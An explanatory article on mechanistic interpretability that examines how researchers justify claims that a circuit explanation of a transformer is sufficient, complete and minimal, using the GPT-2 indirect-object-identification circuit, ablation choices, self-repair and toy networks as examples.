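# How to justify claims that an explanation of a neural network is complete and minimal

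## What it means to call an explanation complete or minimal

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training produces the network's procedure by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and researchers then work backwards from those numbers to a description that a person can follow. Their results tend to be claims such as "these 26 parts of the network perform this task" or "these patterns of internal activity stand for these concepts". Such a description is complete if it includes everything the network relies on for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing else.

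An omission can be the more serious mistake. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, points out that an explanation of average behaviour may miss a pathway that becomes active only under adversarial or unusual prompts. Anyone relying on the explanation for safety would most want to know about that pathway.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes vectors (lists of numbers) for each token position. The numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. They change from input to input, while the weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

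The running vector at each position is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, slightly simplified, layer *i* updates the stream like this:

*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

*a*ᵢ is the output of the layer's attention block and *m*ᵢ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention block consists of several attention heads, each of which moves information between token positions. An MLP works on one position at a time, and its neurons are the individual numbers in its middle layer. Some authors use "neuron" more loosely, for any single coordinate of an activation vector. After the last layer, the network turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The network assigns a higher probability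 of coming next to tokens with higher logits.

Heads and MLPs all add their outputs to the same sum, so each one receives the output of every earlier one. Researchers therefore draw the network as a graph. Its nodes are components, which are parts that researchers can switch off or replace, and its connections link each component to those that receive its output. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input.

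The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The network reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

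One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that signal to turn attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

### Features and dictionaries

Attention heads and neurons are the units the architecture supplies, but they are often poor units of description. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. No short label would describe this neuron accurately. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in activation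 space instead of its own neuron.

A case with two neurons and three properties shows how this can work. Let the three directions be 120 degrees apart:

- *w*₁ = (1, 0)
- *w*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- *w*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first property is present, with strength 1, the neurons take the values (1, 0). Measuring along *w*₁ gives 1, and measuring along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero turns into 0. The network can read off all three properties this way, as long as they occur one at a time. But the first neuron takes a non-zero value for every one of them. When the first two properties occur together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. Zhao gives the general formula, in which *xⱼ* is the strength of property *j*:

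measured value of property *i* = *xᵢ* + Σ (*wᵢ* · *wⱼ*) *xⱼ*, summed over all *j* other than *i*

The sum is interference from other properties. It stays small when few properties are present at once and their directions are close to perpendicular, so superposition works best for rare properties.

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. A dictionary is a learned list of features from which one can rebuild activations, a few features at a time. The most common tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to do this rebuilding. However, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that satisfying formal definitions of "feature" remain elusive. They call the entries of a dictionary "latents", and note that many authors do so because "feature"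 has come to refer to several different ideas.

### Two kinds of claim

The claim that a circuit carries out a behaviour concerns one task. It identifies the parts of the network that produce the behaviour, and a researcher can test it by switching parts off and watching the output. The claim that a set of features is what the network represents is much broader. It covers everything the network does with the activations those features describe, and it assumes that a correct list of features exists.

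Showing that a small circuit of SAE features reproduces a behaviour does not show that those features are the network's own units. Arora and colleagues found that, for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of plain MLP neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features and reproduced the behaviour about as well, so these two measures cannot establish which, if either, are the network's own units. Zhao notes that learning to reconstruct activations also gives no reliable way to separate two properties that always occur together in the data. Zhao concludes that an SAE provides a useful candidate coordinate system, which needs further tests to justify it.

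### Four choices behind every claim

Whether an explanation of a network is complete or minimal depends on choices the researcher makes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, argues that a network has no single correct explanation until someone fixes which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how error is measured. Once these are fixed, the best explanation can be determined objectively. In practice, this means choosing the inputs, the output measure, the unit of description, and what replaces a removed part.

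Whether an explanation is complete depends on the inputs it is meant to cover. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which both names occur twice by inserting a remark such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of these sentences, compared with 0.7% of ordinary IOI sentences. Some heads in the circuit also attended to the extra "Mary", a pattern that the original analysis does not cover. Similarly, the features in an SAE's dictionary depend on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one.

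Which changes count as damage depends on how the output is measured. Suppose the full network gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" 12, and the circuit alone gives them 5 and 2. The logit difference is 3 both times, but in the circuit a third word with a logit of 8 would beat both names. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives to logit difference. KL divergence compares the probabilities of every word in the vocabulary. Task accuracy measures only whether the answer is right, and its supporters prefer it because KL divergence can give too much weight to irrelevant words. For a dictionary, one can measure how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals, or how much worse the network performs when it runs on the rebuilt ones.

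The researcher also chooses the unit of description. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP intact, but the network cannot do the task when all MLPs after the first layer are removed. The claim that 26 heads perform the task therefore assumes that the MLPs are working. The choice of unit also affects the size of a circuit, and so any claim that it is minimal. In the experiments on verb agreement, circuits made of neurons inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLPs' outputs, though both describe the same blocks.

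Finally, the researcher has to choose a value to replace whatever they remove. Zero is the simplest, but later parts of the network may depend on a component's average output, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which is much of the solution, so the "removed" heads would still have supplied it. Dictionaries raise a similar question because they never reconstruct an activation perfectly. The researcher can discard the remainder or, as Arora and colleagues do, include it in the circuit as a separate node when it matters enough.

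Published circuits differ on these points more than their shared vocabulary suggests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tabulates the differences. The IOI evaluation replaces whole heads at specific token positions with averages. ACDC, an automated search method, replaces connections between heads and MLPs at all positions with values from altered inputs. Scores from the two set-ups are therefore not directly comparable.

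### Five properties and their names

With the four choices fixed, an explanation can have any of the following properties.

- Sufficiency: the explanation alone reproduces the behaviour, with the rest of the network ablated.
- Necessity: the behaviour fails when one removes the explained part from the otherwise intact network.
- Completeness: the explanation contains everything the network uses for the behaviour, including backups that take over when another part fails.
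- Minimality: the explanation contains nothing that one could drop.
- Uniqueness: no materially different explanation passes the same tests.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out single MLPs in GPT-2 small, only the loss of the first one seriously damaged performance on the IOI task. That MLP is necessary, but it doesn't by itself explain how the network picks "Mary". A circuit can be sufficient without being complete. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) observes that a circuit can match the whole network's performance and still lack important components, including some that work against the right answer. The paper adds that many circuits may reach the same performance, whereas one that is also complete should be relatively unique.

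Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four strengths of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. The weakest requires only that at least one component be indispensable, and the strongest requires that no smaller circuit suffice. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) defines minimality both in words and with a formula. The verbal definition requires a minimal circuit to exclude nodes that play no causal role, while the formula selects the smallest circuit among the candidates. A circuit can therefore meet the verbal definition without being the one the formula selects.

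Papers also disagree on names for the other properties, and "completeness" causes the most confusion. Wang and colleagues call sufficiency "faithfulness" and use "completeness" in the sense defined above. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) had already called a set of concepts complete if the concept scores alone are enough to recover the model's predictions, which is sufficiency. Zhao's "completeness test" also tests sufficiency.

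Completeness took on another meaning because Wang's version is hard to test. It requires comparing the circuit and the network under a huge number of possible knockouts, and critics doubted that a small sample of them was reliable. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) therefore removes the circuit and checks whether the network then does badly at the task, as do Chen and colleagues and Arora and colleagues. This test takes less computation, but it measures whether the circuit is necessary. On Arora and colleagues' scale, a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which can mislead readers who skip the definitions.

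| Source | Term in the source | What it refers to | Term used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | faithfulness | the circuit alone performs the task as well as the network | sufficiency |
| Wang and colleagues | completeness | the circuit contains every node the network uses for the task | completeness |
| Yeh and colleagues | completeness | the concepts are enough to recover the model's predictions | sufficiency |
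| Zhao | completeness test | the behaviour survives when everything outside the explanation is replaced | sufficiency |
| Chen and colleagues; Arora and colleagues | completeness | performance collapses when the circuit is removed | necessity |
| *Circuit Compositions* | minimality (formula) | the smallest circuit among the candidates | minimality, in its strongest form |

### Two toy networks

In a real language model, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a test has given the right result. Two very small networks avoid this problem.

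The OR network has one input bit X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

The output always equals X and is computed by two routes. Wang and colleagues introduced the idea with two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, and they want an explanation to name both because the network uses both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* simplifies it to the form above. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, though they expect more redundancy when studying a narrow task. Chen and colleagues report that OR-like structures in language models typically join several backup paths for the same function.

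The cancelling-pair network contains a node that does the task and two constant nodes that add up to nothing:

A = X, Y = A + 1 − 1

The +1 node and the −1 node have the same values on every input, and their sum never affects the output. Hadad and colleagues use a more complex example, a six-node network in which one node already equals the output and four of the others cancel in pairs. GPT-2 small offers a looser parallel, since Wang and colleagues found both name mover heads, which raise the logit of a name, and "negative" name mover heads, which lower the logit of the same name.

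Both toy networks are small enough to check by hand. If a circuit is any subset of the internal nodes, the OR network has four possible circuits and the cancelling-pair network has eight.

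## Testing sufficiency by ablating the rest of the network

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers compare its score on the task with the intact network's. Wang and colleagues write M for the whole network and F(C) for the average score on the task with everything outside the circuit C ablated. The sufficiency gap is then

|F(M) − F(C)|

A small gap means that the circuit performs about as well as the network on average. Many papers report a ratio instead. Arora and colleagues measure both scores from F(∅), the score of an empty circuit, which keeps no component intact:

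(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

This ratio is 1 when the circuit matches the network and 0 when it does only as well as the empty circuit. It can exceed 1, because ablation may remove parts that make the right answer less likely, and it can also fall below 0.

Neither formula specifies the value that replaces an ablated activation, and that value can decide whether the circuit passes.

### What each kind of ablation removes

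Zero ablation replaces an activation with 0, which removes everything the component contributes, including any constant that later parts of the network depend on. In the cancelling-pair network, Y = A + 1 − 1, zero-ablating only the −1 node changes the output to X + 1, although that node carries no information about X. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments, but notes that there is no reason to expect 0 to be a neutral value and repeats the experiments with mean ablation.

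Zero ablation can also make a set of components look more sufficient than it is. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison group of heads labelled "near-zero" scored highly in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model when zeros replaced all the other heads. Yet removing this group did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. According to the paper, a high score under zero ablation can come from redundancy or from silencing heads that interfere with the task.

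Zero ablation still suits some questions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders recommend it to researchers who want the IOI circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 small output a name at all. They recommend mean ablation if the circuit only has to choose the right name.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. For example, the average output of a name mover head can still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name. The drawback is that the average may be a value the network never produces.

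Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, defend mean ablation against this objection. They trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, and tested circuits by freezing everything outside the circuit at its average over the training text. They argue that unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and that such values should then lower the score much more often than raise it. They therefore expect that mean ablation may underrate a good circuit but will rarely pass a bad one. This is plausible for a large network, but the argument doesn't prove it.

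Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. The main argument for the method is that each component then has a value it actually produces, though the combination of values may never occur. Resampling also brings in information about the other input, which can push the output towards the wrong answer.

Researchers often choose the other input to differ from the original only in what matters for the task, which some call counterfactual ablation. This limits the confusion, but the test can miss parts of the circuit that handle information the two inputs share. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the network has to remember whether a variable in a Python program holds a set or a string. Both programs in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves information about the name unchanged, and the test misses the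 part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues found that good scores were much easier to get with this method than with mean ablation, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed searching for the replacement that does the least damage. If M(X; a) is the network's output on input X with a component fixed at the value a, and L measures how far that output is from the intact network's, then the replacement is the constant

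*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of L(M(X; *a*), M(X))

They reason that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It can delete information about the current input, or it can "spoof" later components by giving them false or inconsistent information. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the network depends on the component.

A short proof supports choosing the best constant. Zero ablation, averaging over a fixed reference set and random resampling all pick a replacement without regard to the current input. The average damage from any such method is an average of the damage done by individual constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage done by the best constant. Since the best constant also carries no information about the input, any damage beyond what it causes must come from spoofing.

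The extra damage was large. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson also searched for circuits of 1,000 connections under each method. The best circuit's loss with optimal ablation was 88% lower than with resample ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation.

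Li and Janson conclude that small circuits explain more of the network's behaviour than earlier tests suggested. But most of this advantage follows from the definition, so a lower loss does not by itself show that a circuit is a better explanation. A constant fitted to the task can also supply part of what is required for the task, such as a general push towards names, so the circuit doesn't have to provide it.

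### One circuit, several scores

The OR network, in which A and B both copy the input bit X, shows how much the test result can depend on what replaces an ablated component's output. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the proposed circuit is {A}, so the test ablates B.

| Ablation | Value given to B | Accuracy of circuit {A} |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1.0 or 0.5 |
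| Resample, from a random input | 0 or 1, with equal probability | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual, from the opposite input | 1 − X | 0.5 |
| Optimal | 0 | 1.0 |

If B is set to 0, the output is X OR 0, which always equals X. If B is resampled from another input X′, the output is X OR X′. Of the four equally likely combinations, only X = 0 with X′ = 1 gives a wrong answer, so accuracy is 0.75. If the other input is always the opposite of X, the output is always 1, so accuracy is 0.5.

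The result of replacing B with its mean depends on details that don't affect the intact network's output. Suppose the network computes OR by checking whether A + B exceeds a threshold. In the intact network the sum is always 0 or 2, so thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 both work. Fixing B at its mean of 0.5 makes the sum 0.5 when the input is 0, so the network gives the right answer with a threshold of 0.6 but the wrong one with 0.4.

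The perfect score under zero ablation shows that A can do the task if B stays at 0, but not that the network ignores B. Resampling reveals that B affects the output, but it also lowers A's score, even though A copies the input perfectly.

### The score of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads with mean ablation. The circuit includes each head only at particular token positions, so it contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They computed the averages separately for each template, using their three-name sentences. The same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging across templates would have destroyed grammatical information that the task presupposes.

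The gap was 0.46, against the intact network's average logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the network's performance.

A simpler circuit did better on this test, with a sufficiency gap of only 0.1. It left out the negative name movers and the backup heads, which take over when the main name movers fail. Wang and colleagues still preferred the larger circuit because it contains more of what the network uses.

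### How far the score moves

In 2024, Miller and colleagues repeated the IOI test with small changes to the method. They replaced whole heads or single connections, used mean activations or activations from another sentence, and ablated at every token position or only where the circuit's definition called for it. Across these variations, the circuit recovered anywhere from less than 0% to more than 100% of the logit difference.

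Ablating connections instead of heads consistently raised scores, and ablating at every position consistently lowered them. Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which specifies both connections and positions, had a median score well above 100%.

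A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after computing percentages. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit recovers 100% of the network's average logit difference. Computing the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that computing percentages first gave the same circuit substantially higher scores.

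Miller and colleagues found that which connections belong in a circuit can depend on the ablation method, even in tiny transformers compiled from a known program. One of these transformers calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it supplies only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling leaves the information unchanged, so the connection can be left out.

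An earlier comparison of three automated search methods counted this connection as part of the true circuit, even though the methods used resampling. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit, but all three scored perfectly against the circuit required under resampling. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of inputs is defined only once the researcher has chosen an ablation, because that choice determines what the circuit has to do.

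The problem extends beyond GPT-2 small and the methods of 2024. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models. Keeping all outgoing connections of the circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. When they reran part of the analysis with zero ablation, the larger models' performance fell to near chance.

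*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a task in which the network completes the documentation of a Python function. The paper finds circuits by swapping in activations from altered prompts. Under mean ablation, its circuits for two newer models, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one for Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The paper defends its method by limiting its claim. It does not require the circuits to work with all other activity set to zero, and it uses the same kind of ablation for every size comparison. This makes the comparisons between circuits fair, but it does not show which circuits would work under a different test.

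The IOI circuit's score also depends on the ablation method. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same 26 heads on the scale that starts from the empty circuit, and got 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with optimal ablation and 0.644 with resampling.

### What the average hides

F(C) is an average, so a circuit can score well while behaving differently from the network on many inputs, because overshoots on some inputs can cancel shortfalls on others. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores for individual sentences could span 50 percentage points.

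Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which a circuit matches the full network worst. They tested three published circuits with resample ablation, pairing each of 1,000 task inputs with each of 1,000 altered inputs to get a million pairs. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two assign the same probabilities.

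| Task | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Naming a later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit's worst failures often involved ordinary sentences from the task that mentioned romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The circuit for naming a later year did better, and its most likely answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

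The test itself may cause part of the damage in the other two tasks. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the altered sentence differ in its object and place as well as its names, which makes resampling harsher than in the original data. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same altered input, and the circuit tended to predict "file", a word that appeared only in that input. Li and Janson call this spoofing. These failures still show that components outside the circuit can change the answer, but they may exaggerate how badly the circuit represents the network on normal inputs.

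Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness without searching for extreme inputs. GPT-2 small fails the IOI task so rarely that its errors barely affect an average. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with the network on 99.5% of the sentences the network got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit gave the right name for the rest of the sentences the network got wrong, and this higher accuracy makes it a worse explanation of the network.

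With resampling, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the network's errors, but agreement on correct answers fell to about 91%. With optimal ablation, which does the least damage, the circuit reproduced only 10.0% of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 head-position pairs raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%.

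Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. With the heads restored, the circuit had newly reproduced errors on 137 sentences. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information in those heads with what they carry for the word "snack", the circuit chose the right name again on 107 of the 137. This fits the earlier suspicion about romantic objects, because the published circuit leaves out heads through which the object affects the choice of name.

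### Whether a circuit works on variants of its own task

A circuit may also do well on the sentences used to find it but fail on others that pose the same problem. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with GPT-2 small and two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the network's connections and tested it on the other variants.

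A transfer counted as a failure only when the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only, and 7 in neither. Circuits transferred both ways for all nine pairs in the task of completing a repeated sequence, compared with 3 of 21 pairs for IOI.

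The largest group of pairs came from a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the network has to name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A researcher who had tested only questions about the first object could easily have mistaken this circuit for the network's general method of looking up an object.

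Some other variations matter much less. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the copying task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were in the training data. In the four larger Pythia models, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on the kind of tokens used to find them and 86% to 95% on the other kinds. Since circuits transfer across some variations but not others, a failure to transfer is informative, and researchers have to test the variations their claim covers.

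Adding more variants to the data does not guarantee a single explanation either. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B, this mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits found on each task alone. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored only 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. The mixed circuit did score well on both tasks, but it combined two largely different mechanisms.

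## Testing completeness by searching for parts that were left out

A sufficiency test can show that a circuit does the task on its own, but not whether the network has other ways of doing it. For example, the circuit {A} in the OR network passes under zero ablation even though the network also uses B. To find omissions like this, researchers disable parts of the circuit and check whether the rest of the network can still do the task.

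### Heads that take over when others fail

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem while checking their IOI circuit. They had found three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. To make sure they had not missed any, they knocked out all three at once, and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues selected eight of them as "backup name mover heads", using a cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two copy both names equally, and the other two attend mainly to the wrong name. The negative name movers also pushed less strongly against the right name, and one of them began to push towards it.

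Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness to damage. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in models trained without dropout, another layer still compensated.

This behaviour, called self-repair, is common but irregular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text in several model families. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later steps have made up the other 0.3. The paper found partial self-repair for many heads in later layers. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

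Perhaps 30% of the repair involved no backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. A small drop after an ablation therefore doesn't by itself show that a backup exists.

### Comparing the circuit and the network under the same knockouts

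Wang and colleagues turned their discovery into a criterion. Let K be any set of components in the circuit C, and let C \ K be the circuit without them. The circuit is complete if, for every possible K, the gap

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small. In other words, the circuit should respond to damage in the same way as the whole network M.

The table applies the criterion to the OR network, with zero ablation and with X equally likely to be 0 or 1.

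| Circuit C | Components removed (K) | Accuracy of the remaining circuit | Accuracy of the remaining network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {A} | A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| {A, B} | A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {A, B} | A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing A from the circuit {A} leaves nothing, so the output is always 0, which is right half the time. With A removed, the full network still has B and makes no mistakes. The 0.5 gap in accuracy shows that the circuit is missing something.

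Checking every K is impractical for a real circuit, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead chose sets in three ways. They drew ten sets at random, removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and ran a greedy search. The search built K one head at a time, choosing each head from a few random candidates to make the gap as large as possible.

The random sets and the whole classes produced only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search showed that it was incomplete by finding sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact network's logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two heads that help detect the repeated name, and one head that passes information to them. Wang and colleagues could not explain why such mixtures exposed a difference, so they did not know what the circuit lacked.

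They also tested the simpler circuit, without backup or negative heads, that had done better on sufficiency. Knocking out random sets of heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that this circuit was incomplete, because the damaged network did much better than the damaged circuit. When greedy search chose the knockouts, the gap between network and circuit was similarly large for both circuits. Including the backup and negative heads therefore helped the explanation predict the effects of some knockouts, but not of the worst ones.

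Random sampling can also give noisy scores. Chen and colleagues ran three automated circuit search methods repeatedly with different random seeds and scored the resulting circuits on random choices of K. With five choices of K per circuit, the standard deviation of the score was larger than its average for two of the three methods, and nearly as large for the third. With 30 choices, it was still about half the average or slightly less.

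Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for a necessity test that compares the network without the circuit to a network with everything ablated. This amounts to checking a single set, K = C. The test would catch the omission in the OR network, where removing {A} leaves accuracy at 1.0, but it does not check partial knockouts, where the greedy search found the IOI circuit's failures.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) infers completeness from the circuit's performance alone. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the network's margin for the right answer, while an enlarged set of 189 heads did better than the intact network. The paper concludes that the larger circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. By that standard {A} would also count as complete, so the result supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient but leaves open whether the network has other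 routes to the right answer.

### Objections to the criterion

Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin argue in a post on the forum LessWrong that the formula does not match the ordinary meaning of "complete". One objection is that K can be the empty set, which makes the gap equal to the sufficiency gap. Any circuit that fails the sufficiency test therefore also fails the completeness test, and a researcher can't tell from a bad score which problem the circuit has.

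They also object that the test only removes components from the circuit and never adds any. One might expect a completeness test to check whether adding a component would improve the explanation. The formula can show that something is missing, as in the OR network, but it does not identify the missing part.

In their strangest case, a circuit becomes complete when it loses a component. In the cancelling-pair network, Y = A + 1 − 1, the circuit {A, +1} always gives the wrong output and so fails with K empty. Dropping the +1 node leaves {A}, which passes for every K. The original failure is still somewhat reasonable, because {A, +1} lacks the −1 node that cancels the +1, and adding that node would also fix the problem.

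### Whether dormant backups belong in an explanation

The criterion also requires a circuit to include every backup component. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin illustrate this with a node B₁ that does part of a task and suppresses a second node, B₂, which could do the same job. When B₁ is removed, B₂ takes over. A circuit without B₂ fails the test because removing B₁ breaks the circuit but not the network. They call this a debatable design decision.

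The case against including B₂ is that it acts only when a researcher interferes, so an explanation of how the network produced a particular answer on an ordinary input can leave it out. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare this to a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

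One remedy is to hold possible backups at their normal values while testing a component. Without this precaution, corrupting the name movers in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while corrupting the backups lowered it by 0.74. With the precaution, the drops were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Researchers can therefore identify the heads the model normally relies on while still acknowledging that the backups exist.

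Backups arguably belong in a circuit because people use circuits to predict what will happen when they change a network. If someone disabled the three name movers to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences, the model would keep completing them almost as before. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue on similar grounds in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a causal explanation of a self-repairing network has to cover what happens when its main components fail.

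Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. An explanation of how the network normally operates can omit a part that is inactive during normal operation, but an explanation meant to predict the effects of damage has to include that part.

For the IOI circuit, the choice may matter less than it seems, because many of the backups appear to be active even when the name movers are intact. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the effect of each backup head with and without the name movers. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same effect either way. Among the others, one head's effect rose from +0.05 to +0.31 when the name movers were ablated, and another went from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

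Even heads that change in this way may not be switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal in an important component gradually instead of removing it all at once. They write λ for the strength of the signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is a neutral midpoint and −1 is its value for the opposite answer. They found that the contribution of a later component *r* roughly follows a straight line:

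*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Suppose ownᵣ is 0.2 and γᵣ is −0.5. In the intact network, *r* contributes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it works against the right answer. When λ falls to 0, it contributes +0.2. An ordinary ablation would make *r* look like a backup that had just switched on, although its response to the signal never changed. If a component really did switch on, its contribution would stay flat at first as λ fell, and then rise.

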